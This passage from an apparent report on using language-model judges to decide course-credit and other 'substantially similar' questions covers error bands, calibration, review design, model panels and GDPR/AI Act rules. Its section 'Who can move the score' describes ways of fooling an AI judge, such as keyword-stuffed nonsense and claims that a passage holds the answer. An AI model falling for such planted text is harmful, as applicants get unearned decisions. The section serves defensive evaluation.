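Each statement appeared in about 55% of the answers, so the sum of p(1 − p) over the ten statements is about 2.47. The correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, or a variance of 4.67. KR-20 is then 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52. This calculation uses no information about the judge. As with the Swiss medical exams, the result depends heavily on the spread of the scores. In simulations with a fixed error rate, changing only that spread moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

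The dependability index takes the pass mark into account. It is the estimated average squared distance of the answers' underlying scores from the pass mark, divided by the same average for the observed scores, which includes chance variation between items. The index is high when most answers are far from the pass mark. Here the judge's average total was 5.97, almost exactly on the pass mark of six, so the index was close to its minimum. At a pass mark of four it was 0.741. An index of 0.516 does not mean that about half of the decisions are right.

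Livingston–Lewis accuracy does estimate how often decisions are correct, but by a different standard. It treats the ten items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items, and counts a decision as correct if it matches the decision that the whole pool would give. Suppose an answer would satisfy exactly 60% of the pool and so deserves to pass. The chance that it satisfies at least six of ten randomly drawn items is only 63%, so even a perfect judge would fail it 37% of the time. This standard is sensible for an exam, but it makes less sense for credit transfer, where the checklist contains the outcomes that the course requires and is not a sample.

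Zhu also objects to a rule in the study by Choi and colleagues that a reliability below 0.7 is a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Reliability, too, rises and falls with the spread of the texts that the model scores.

The 90.0% figure has a 95% interval of 85% to 95%. It falls to 77.1% if the 30 answers without readable verdicts count as errors, and a real institution would still have to decide those applications. The task was also easier than most because the answers repeated the checklist statements word for word. Still, the figure measures whether the judge made the right decisions. Zhu could calculate it only because the correct verdicts were known, and a university has to get those from its staff.

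Calibration also has to count false accepts and false rejects separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so only one of its 85 errors was a false reject. At a pass mark of six it made 18 wrong decisions, and at least 17 of them must have been false accepts, but its accuracy would still have been 90.0% if all 18 had been false rejects.

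## Handling cases close to the cutoff

Even with a calibrated judge and a carefully chosen cutoff of 80, pairs of courses that score 81 may deserve refusal almost as often as credit. The university can give credit for scores well above the cutoff, refuse it for scores well below, and have staff decide the cases in between, which form the review band.

### Guard bands

Inspectors who check products against a limit have the same problem, because every instrument has some error. The main guidance, OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), comes from a joint committee of international measurement organisations. If every product that measures within the limit passes, the verdict on one that measures almost exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being wrong. A guard band is a safety margin between the limit and the value at which the inspector acts.

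The margin can guard against either wrongly passing a case or wrongly failing one. A buyer may want a product to pass only if it clears the limit by the full margin. Police need a driver's measured speed to exceed the limit by the full margin, because a speeding ticket requires clear evidence. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, the measured speed has to reach about 107 km/h before the police can be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding.

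When there are only two possible verdicts, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Most drivers measured at 105 km/h really were speeding, but they get no ticket. A follow-up test can reduce this conflict. In another of OIML's examples, a laboratory screens farm animals for a banned steroid with a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. It treats samples that measure 2.37 or more as suspect and sends them for a confirmation test.

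ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for accredited laboratories, describe a rule with four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The conditional verdicts are for results within a margin on either side of the limit. A university could send applications with either conditional verdict to review. ILAC also expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement, because a result that passes with one margin can fail with a wider one. A university should likewise set its margin before it sees the applications.

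### A review band for a cutoff of 80

Suppose the tests in the earlier sections found three sources of error in a judge's scores. The standard deviation is 2 points when the university repeats the same input, 3 when it rewords the question, and 4 for whatever difference from the staff's scores remains. If the three errors are independent, their variances add up:

combined standard deviation = √(2² + 3² + 4²) = √29, or about 5.4

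In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The margin is therefore 1.645 × 5.4, or about 8.9 points, and the review band runs from about 71 to 89. A pair that deserves a score just below 80 has a 5% chance of scoring above the band and getting credit automatically, and a pair that deserves exactly 80 has the same chance of being refused automatically. The chance of a wrong automatic verdict is lower for pairs further from the cutoff.

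| Highest chance of a wrong automatic verdict | Margin | Review band | Share reviewed if scores spread evenly over 0 to 100 | Share reviewed if scores spread evenly over 70 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 73 to 87 | 14% | 69% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 71 to 89 | 18% | 89% |
| 2.5% | 10.6 | 69 to 91 | 21% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 16.6 | 63 to 97 | 33% | 100% |

The figures in the last two columns have a large effect on the budget. If each review takes ten minutes, staff need about 333 hours to read all of a year's 2,000 pairs. The 5% band reduces this to 59 hours for the wide spread of scores but only to 295 hours for the narrow one. The narrow spread is probably closer to a university's real applications.

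A university with too few staff for these reviews might narrow the band until its staff can handle them. With a band from 77 to 83, staff would review only 30% of the narrow pool, but the chance of a wrong automatic verdict at the cutoff would rise to 29%.

More runs of the judge don't help much, because averaging them reduces only the smallest of the three errors. Four runs with the same wording reduce the margin from 8.9 to 8.4, and four runs with different wordings reduce it to 7.2. Even unlimited runs and wordings would leave a margin of 6.6, because the judge would still differ from the staff.

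### Errors that the margin misses

The calculation assumes that the three errors are independent, roughly normal, equally large for every pair and zero on average. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, a vague course description may cause all three errors and push the score in the same direction. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is 7.4 and the band runs from 68 to 92. Every pair in the narrow pool would then need a review.

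A constant error does more damage. OIML's guide assumes that the inspector has corrected all known systematic errors, and the band used here depends on the same assumption. If the judge is five points too lenient and the band stays at 71 to 89, a pair that deserves just under 80 gets automatic credit 24% of the time instead of 5%. Correcting the scores or moving the whole band up by five points fixes this.

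The error can also differ between kinds of course. If the standard deviation is 3 for half the courses and 7 for the other half, the overall figure is still 5.4. But at the cutoff, the chance of a wrong automatic verdict is about 0.2% for the first half and 10% for the second.

Measuring the total error directly is simpler and safer. The university takes one score from the judge for each labelled pair, subtracts the staff's score, and calculates the standard deviation of the differences. If the university always uses the same wording, this standard deviation already includes all three errors, so adding the repetition and wording errors would make the band too wide.

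The calibration curve offers another way to set the band, one that needs only human verdicts, not scores. This method extends the earlier cost rule by including the cost of a review. Suppose a false accept is ten times as costly as a review, a false reject is five times as costly, and reviewers decide correctly. Automatic credit is then worthwhile only if the chance of eligibility is above 90%, and automatic refusal only if it is below 20%. For the judge in the calibration example, this gives a band from about 71 to 97. If the university required a 95% chance for automatic credit, that judge could not approve anything, since even a score of 100 corresponds to a chance of only about 93%.

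### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors without assuming that they are normally distributed or unbiased. The university takes labelled pairs, calculates how far the judge's score was from the staff's score on each, and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. With 99 pairs and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th distance. In general, it is number (1 − α)(n + 1) in the sorted list, rounded up, where n is the number of pairs and α is the error rate the university accepts. If the margin is 9 points, the range for a new pair with a score of 84 is 75 to 93. This includes the cutoff of 80, so the pair goes to review.

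The range is guaranteed to contain the staff's score for at least 90% of new pairs on average. This holds however poor the judge is, because a worse judge gets wider ranges. But the new pairs have to resemble the labelled ones, as if all of them had been drawn in random order from the same pool.

The guarantee holds only on average, which is a serious limitation for a university with a cutoff. Suppose 90% of pairs are clear and 10% are close to the cutoff. If the ranges contain the staff's score for 95% of the clear pairs but only 45% of the close ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%. That satisfies the guarantee, even though the ranges miss the staff's score for most of the close pairs, where accuracy matters most. ILAC gives a similar warning about instruments, where an average false-accept risk of 2% can go with a risk of nearly 50% for a particular item. The university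 can reduce the problem by calculating a separate margin from labelled pairs that the judge scored near the cutoff. The guarantee then holds on average within that group, though still not for each pair.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, applied the method to summaries of news articles. Four models, all from 2024 or early 2025, rated 240 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The reference rating was the average of three human ratings, rounded to a whole number. The method's sets of possible ratings were meant to contain the reference rating at least 90% of the time, and they did so in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and criterion.

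| Criterion | Average number of ratings in the set, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.0 |
| Coherence | 3.9 |
| Consistency with the article | 4.8 |
| Fluency | 4.9 |

A set that contains all five ratings always includes the correct one, but it provides no information about the summary. Even the smaller sets would leave much to review. With a cutoff of 4 and a margin of one point, a 5 passes and a 1 or 2 fails, but a person has to review every 3 and 4. With a margin of two points, even a 5 can't be accepted automatically.

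Gupta and Kumar suggest trusting a rating when its set has at most two members and considering human review when it has five. To support this, they report a correlation of 0.58 between set size and the judge's error across all four criteria. Within a single criterion, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.34, so most of the pooled correlation probably comes from differences between criteria. Their formula also assigns the same set to all summaries that get the same rating from one judge on one criterion. The method is therefore useful for finding which criteria a judge can handle, but much less useful for identifying difficult summaries. For eligibility, whether a set includes the cutoff also matters more than its size.

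### Judges that abstain

Another approach controls the error rate among the verdicts that the university accepts from the judge, and leaves the rest to someone else. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested this on choices between two chatbot answers. They asked each judge about both orders of the answers and averaged the probabilities, so a judge that picked an answer because it came first was scored as uncertain. They then chose the loosest confidence threshold at which the accepted verdicts on labelled examples had few enough errors. For a 10% target, the number of errors plus one can be at most a tenth of the number of accepted verdicts, so 100 accepted verdicts can include at most nine errors.

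On new examples, 9.7% to 9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, compared with 12% to 27% when the judges decided every comparison. At these lower error rates, the weakest judge decided only 25% of the comparisons on one benchmark, while a stronger one decided 98% on another.

The same count could set the edges of a review band, although Badshah and colleagues did not test scores. For a 5% target, the university would set the upper edge at the lowest score where the number of ineligible pairs at or above it is at most 5% of all labelled pairs in that range, minus one. If there were 60 labelled pairs in that range, 5% would be three, so two could be ineligible. The university should set the lower edge separately, using false rejects, because a 5% overall error rate could be all false accepts. Like conformal prediction, this method guarantees only an average error rate, and the errors will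 tend to cluster at the edges of the band.

A judge's unadjusted confidence is a poor substitute for labelled examples. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* reports a 2026 test in which GPT-4 decided only when its confidence was at least 85%. On two of four datasets, its agreement with people was below 85% in all 1,000 trials.

A model's stated confidence can be higher when it has less information. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how weighted dice would land. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the weighting. When the description almost gave the answer, its predictions were nearly perfect, but its stated confidence was 15.

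### Escalating to a stronger judge

An uncertain verdict can go to a stronger model rather than straight to a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, started with a small, cheap model and moved on to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 whenever the current model was not confident enough. If GPT-4 was not confident enough either, the system gave no verdict. The models are long out of date, but the design is still useful. When choosing between two summaries with a target of 90% agreement with people, the system decided 56% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 made fewer than half of those decisions. Used alone with a 90% confidence threshold, GPT-4 met the target in only 42% of trials.

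For courses, more information may help more than a stronger model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system for checking factual answers in which an uncertain judge first searches the web for evidence and tries again, and only then passes the case to a person. A university could similarly ask the student for the full syllabus before starting a review. If a one-paragraph description doesn't mention laboratory work, neither a stronger model nor a staff member can tell from it whether the course includes any.

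The cases that would teach the university most about its judge can differ from those that need a decision. Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences with 100 human labels each to separate uncertainty that more labels could reduce from real disagreement among people. Collecting more labels for the pairs with the most reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing pairs by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well. When improving the judge, it makes sense to skip pairs on which people really disagree, but a student whose application divides the staff still needs a decision.

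### Panels of models

Disagreement among runs, prompts or models is a sign that a case needs review, and it tends to be more common in close cases. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, judges were roughly three times as inconsistent when the answers were close in quality. Panels of models improved consistency by up to 15%. But agreement is a weaker signal than disagreement, because models often make the same mistakes.

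In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

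The number of independent judges that a panel is worth depends on k, the number of judges, and r, the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Changing the prompt had almost no effect, and having the models reason first lowered the number slightly, to 1.9. Some of the shared errors may come from sentence pairs that people also found ambiguous, but the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

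All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9% of those answers were wrong. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. A university that reviewed every split verdict would catch many errors, but it would have to check 68% of the pairs and would still miss the 29 unanimous errors. Reviewing split verdicts also doesn't help when models converge on one of several human readings, as they did in the Thai bar examination.

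More recent panels gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompt styles and training runs did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shops, and found that they were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another developer helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

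Still, the panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 27 models that graded German law exams. Pooled grades matched the examiners' better than any single model's did, though grading exams is a different task from scoring similarity. A panel of a few models from different developers may therefore be worth its cost, but it will narrow the review band less than the number of models suggests. If nine models each have a total error of 5.4 points and their errors correlate at 0.39, their average score needs a review band from 74 to 86. If the errors were independent, 77 to 83 would be enough.

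### What the reviewer should receive

A reviewer who sees a score of 73 before reading the course descriptions will probably lean towards refusal, because people's estimates tend to shift towards a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. If reviewers mostly repeat the judge's verdict, the review adds delay and is not much of a check. Reviewers should therefore start with both full course descriptions, the eligibility rule and the list of required outcomes, without the judge's score or verdict.

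After reading both texts, reviewers should see the decisive differences, with the relevant passages side by side. If one chemistry course promises laboratory work and the other rules it out, for example, they should see those two sentences together. The judge can prepare this comparison, but a list of five omissions and no matches would also anchor the reviewers' decision. The comparison should therefore cover every required outcome, whether or not the courses match on it. A program should check that each quoted passage occurs in the source text.

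The reviewer then records a verdict and a reason before seeing the judge's score and explanation. It seems reasonable to let the reviewer change the verdict after seeing them, since the judge's explanation may include something the reviewer missed. The university should keep both verdicts. The first can serve as a new reference label because the judge's score didn't influence it.

Some of the files sent to reviewers should come from outside the band around the cutoff, where the judge's verdicts are applied automatically, and reviewers shouldn't know which ones these are. Otherwise reviewers know that every file is a close case, and nobody checks the automatic verdicts. If reviewers agree with the judge on all of 60 randomly chosen automatic verdicts, they would probably dispute fewer than 5% of all automatic verdicts.

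Staff also disagree most about close cases. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many markers graded the same law-exam answers. On a scale from 0 to 18, the harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. It is worth having a second reviewer judge close cases without seeing the first verdict, and a third reviewer break ties.

Some cases will remain unclear. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* allow for an inconclusive test result but give no rules for what to do next. A university needs such a rule. For example, it could give the student the credit if the syllabus doesn't settle the matter and the faculty considers a false rejection worse than a false acceptance.

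### Does a band just create two new cutoffs?

The review band seems to have replaced one arbitrary cutoff with two, one at each end. A pair that scores 88 now goes to a reviewer, while a pair that scores 90 gets credit at once, although the judge can't reliably distinguish between them.

The edges of the band do less harm than a single cutoff, because crossing one changes who decides and often leaves the outcome the same. A pair that deserves an 89 falls in the band about half the time, but if a reviewer would approve it, the student gets credit either way. Two applications with a pair that deserves an 80 could easily get opposite verdicts under a single cutoff. With the band, they can get opposite automatic verdicts only if one scores above 89 and the other below 71. Even if the whole 5.4-point error varied independently between them, this would happen only about 0.5% of the time.

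The objection is right if reviewers and the judge apply different standards. Suppose reviewers approve only 80% of the pairs that score between 86 and 88. A student just below the upper edge then has a one in five chance of refusal, while a student just above it has none. The university can check its own records for this. Reviewers should approve nearly all pairs just inside the upper edge and refuse nearly all pairs just inside the lower one. If they don't do so at one of the edges, the university should move that edge outwards.

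Even when the standards match, students in the band have to wait longer. If the wait could make them lose a place in the next course, the university can hold back the automatic verdicts and send out all the results on the same day.

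## Choosing which eligibility decisions to give to the judge

With the 5% review band, the judge settles only about one application in nine under the narrow spread of scores, compared with more than four in five under the wide spread. A university should estimate what share of its cases fall near the cutoff before paying for labels and calibration, because that share limits how much reading the judge can save.

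### When a wrong verdict is tolerable

The harm from a wrong verdict depends partly on whether anyone notices it. A student wrongly refused credit has a reason to complain, but a student wrongly given credit does not, and that mistake may come to light only when the student fails an exam a year later. Complaints therefore give a misleading picture of a judge's errors, and a university should be most careful with mistakes that nobody will report or that it cannot undo.

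Automatic verdicts also need a criterion that people agree on. The Thai bar examination's regulation did not cover the disputed point, and none of the 26 models agreed with examiner A on it. Using one of those models to make the decisions would have settled the policy without any person having chosen it.

An applicant should be able to get reasons and a new decision. The judge's written explanation is not enough, since the models tested by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave plausible arguments for opposite answers to the same question. A new decision by someone who has not seen the score is a better safeguard. The judge should also be supervised more closely if the people who write the texts gain from a higher score.

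### Ordering, screening out and deciding alone

The safest role for a judge is to order the cases that staff will read. How strictly the judge scores doesn't matter because only the ranking is used, and a mistake can delay a case but not decide it. This holds only if staff read every case. If they have time for only 600 of 2,000 pairs, rank 600 becomes a cutoff that nobody has calibrated.

A judge can also screen out clear failures and leave the rest to people. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this role, though it tested relevance rather than similarity. Nine models, all now out of date, labelled 4,222 search results that professional assessors had already graded. For the five strongest models, "not relevant" labels were right 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, while "relevant"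 labels were right only 39% to 69% of the time.

Part of that gap arises because two thirds of the passages in the pool were irrelevant. Based on the published figures, GPT-4 with the shortest prompt rejected about 65% of the irrelevant passages and 11% of the relevant ones. If a university's judge had the same error rates and 80 of every 100 applicants deserved credit, it would refuse 13 of the 20 who deserve refusal and 9 of the 80 who deserve credit. About 41% of its refusals would then be wrong, compared with 8% in the original pool.

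The screening threshold therefore has to be far below the cutoff, so the screen may remove very little. On the calibration curve from the earlier example, the chance of eligibility drops below 5% at a score of about 60, and none of the 200 labelled pairs scored that low. Screening is more useful when most submissions have almost no chance of being eligible.

Letting the judge decide alone makes sense only when all the conditions are favourable. The three tasks below differ greatly in how favourable their conditions are.

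### Removing near-duplicate documents

An archive that removes near-copies from its collection can usually let the judge decide alone. Nobody loses a right when a second copy disappears from the search results, and the archive can restore the copy if it has kept the file.

The main difficulty is the number of comparisons. A collection of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs. If the judge wrongly matched one pair in 10,000, it would produce about 5,000 false matches. A program that needs less compute should therefore pick out the likely pairs first, for example by counting shared phrases, and the judge should compare only those. Another risk is a chain of matches, where document A may match B and B may match C, although A and C are not close. The archive can avoid this by comparing every candidate for removal with the copy it intends to keep.

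In collections of contracts or medical instructions, a program should list the exact differences between similar documents, and a person should approve any removal. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a score of 90 or more to 99% of pairs of long documents that differed by one negated sentence, so a cutoff of 90 could remove the only version that contains the "not".

### Granting course credit

Course credit meets fewer of the conditions. Many applications are probably close to the cutoff, a false reject can set a student back a term, and the professors in the transfer-credit proposal disagreed widely about which courses to accept. It seems better for staff to decide, while the judge puts the applications in order and prepares the comparison of outcomes.

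The university can avoid much of the reading by recording each decision and reusing it until either course changes. If 2,000 applications involve only 500 different pairs of courses, staff need about 83 hours at ten minutes a pair instead of 333. Reusing decisions also gives every student with the same pair the same answer.

These records would also provide labels, so after a few hundred decisions the university could let the judge approve electives that score above the level where staff have nearly always approved them. I would still leave refusals to staff, since a refusal does more harm to the student and is harder to justify with a number.

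### "Substantially similar" laws and contracts

A real rule of this kind is section 26(2)(b) of Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act. It lets the federal cabinet exempt organisations from the federal rules if cabinet is satisfied that "legislation of a province that is substantially similar to this Part" applies to them. Cabinet has made exemption orders for private-sector laws in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia.

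Quebec's law is older than the federal one, so nobody drafted it to match the federal text. It qualifies because it protects people to an equivalent degree. A provincial law that copied the federal one almost word for word but left out the independent body that investigates complaints should fail, even though it would probably get a very high similarity score.

There are also far too few such decisions to calibrate a judge, and each one affects millions of people. A judge can still help by matching each federal provision to its provincial counterpart, but lawyers and ministers have to decide whether the differences matter.

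A company that checks thousands of supplier contracts against its own template is in a better position because it sets the criterion itself and can list the clauses that suppliers may not change. The judge can compare each contract with the template clause by clause and put the contracts with the most serious departures first. A lawyer should read any contract in which a listed clause has changed, however high its overall score.

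### Two committees and 166 papers

The best argument for letting a judge decide is that people are inconsistent too. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These counts give a kappa of only 0.33.

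The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got almost the same result. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* and also calculate what would have happened with stricter and more lenient standards.

| Papers accepted in 2021 | Acceptance rate | Committees disagree | Accepted papers that the other committee rejects |
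|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 5.8% | 88.8% |
| All except the borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% |

Under a stricter standard, the two committees disagreed on fewer papers because both rejected nearly everything, but the list of accepted papers became more arbitrary. An institution that raises its cutoff to be safe may see the same effect, so it should report how many of its approvals a second reader would have refused.

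A fixed judge's consistency between runs isn't equivalent to the conference's result, which compared two different groups of people. Even the judge with an error of four points had a kappa of 0.55 between runs in the narrow pool, which looks good by comparison, but much of that consistency comes from using only one judge. The equivalent test would use two different judges, and Guo found that two versions of Claude favoured accepting 82% and 12% of the same papers.

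Consistent decisions can also be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. They add that when errors are unavoidable, some variation may be useful because it can prevent one kind of paper from being rejected every time. Suppose five universities each have a 50% chance of wrongly refusing an unusual but adequate course. If their staff decide independently, a student who applies to all five has about a 3% chance of five refusals. If all five use the same judge and it refuses that course, all five will refuse the student.

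A judge shouldn't have to meet a standard of correctness that people have never met, and the human committees were not clearly right either. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05), although they did correlate among rejected papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but this suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

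The case for a fixed judge is strongest where staff agree on the criterion and labelled cases show that the judge's errors near the cutoff are no worse than the staff's and don't fall mainly on one kind of applicant. The judge then has an advantage over a committee, because the university can rerun it. If staff discover that it misreads part-time courses, they can find and reopen every affected application, whereas with a committee they would have to guess which decisions the same misunderstanding had influenced.

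Equal treatment alone is a weaker reason to use the judge. Staff can treat identical pairs of courses equally by checking a record of past decisions, so the judge helps only with new pairs that resemble old ones.

### Who can move the score

A college that wants its students to get credit elsewhere can rewrite its course descriptions in the receiving university's words without changing what it teaches. Once the college knows the cutoff, it can keep editing until the similarity score is high enough.

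Alaofi and colleagues tested a cruder form of this by inserting search queries into strings of random words. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these nonsense passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o made this error much less often. When they instead added a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer, most of the larger models were not misled. Ordinary agreement figures did little to reveal the weakness, since the shortest prompt scored well on kappa but was among the most vulnerable to such manipulation.

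Current models probably resist such tricks better. But that doesn't help with a copied list of outcomes, because the two descriptions do match and the judge has no information about what happens in the classroom. The university needs evidence that is harder to rewrite, such as past exam papers or the later grades of students who received credit.

Applicants can also exploit noise by applying repeatedly. If the standard deviation is 4, a pair of courses with an average score of 76 passes a cutoff of 80 in 16% of runs. With five attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 58%. The university should therefore store the score and reuse it if an applicant resubmits the same texts, and send edited versions to a person.

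Hiding the cutoff would offer little protection, since applicants can work out roughly where it is from past results. It would also make refusals harder to challenge.

The university can change the scores too, because it writes the prompt. In the study by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4 labelled 31%, 53% and 57% of the passages relevant under three reasonable prompts. The assessors had labelled 33% relevant. A department that wants to admit fewer transfer students could choose the strictest wording and present it as neutral. To prevent this, someone with no stake in the pass rate should choose the prompt, using labelled pairs, before any real applications arrive. The university should also publish the pass rates for the wordings it rejected.

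### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, the most important rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts any "decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to the DPO Centre's *Article 22*, such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. If an institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

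In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. On that reading, a university can't refuse students automatically and wait for one to object.

Refusing course credit probably counts as a significant effect, since it can add a term to a student's degree. Automatically screening out clear failures is therefore legally riskier than it looks, because no person makes the decision to refuse. Having the judge rank applications is much safer if staff then read all of them. The article usually won't cover near-duplicate removal or contracts between companies, because neither involves a decision about an individual.

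A decision may still count as automated if a person simply approves whatever the judge recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The United Kingdom now has its own version of the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, under which a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Reading both course descriptions before seeing the score would arguably count as meaningful involvement.

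The EU may still amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, including one to Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped the Article 22 change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own. Article 22 therefore still applies as adopted.

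The EU AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, but most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

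The Act classifies only some systems used in education as high-risk. The listed uses include deciding who gets access to an institution and evaluating learning outcomes, but the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A judge that grants or refuses credit on its own is therefore more likely to be high-risk than one that prepares a comparison for staff. The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in 2026, and a university that plans to use a judge beyond 2027 should check the final version.

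### A record to publish

Applicants and outside auditors should be able to see what the judge does and how often it is wrong. One page is enough. The entries below use invented figures for a university that lets its judge approve electives and leaves all other decisions to staff.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | A completed course counts if it covers the required course's outcomes, including any laboratory work |
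| Who decides | Automatic credit for electives that score 92 or more; staff decide all other cases, including every refusal |
| Judge | Dated model version, settings and full prompt; last changed on 1 June |
| Reference labels | Three staff members read each of 300 pairs and were unanimous on 216 |
| Wrong approvals | Staff would have refused 4 of 100 new pairs scoring 92 or more (95% interval: 2% to 10%) |
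| Stability | Among pairs within ten points of 92, 11% of verdicts changed on an identical second run and 20% under another wording |
| Choice of cutoff | The faculty board decided that a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong refusal |
| Use last year | 1,200 applications, of which the judge approved 260 |
| Challenge | Reasons on request, and a new decision within ten working days by someone who has not seen the score |

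The university should update the record whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the cutoff. It should also keep the old versions online so that a student who was refused credit can see the rule and error rates that applied at the time.
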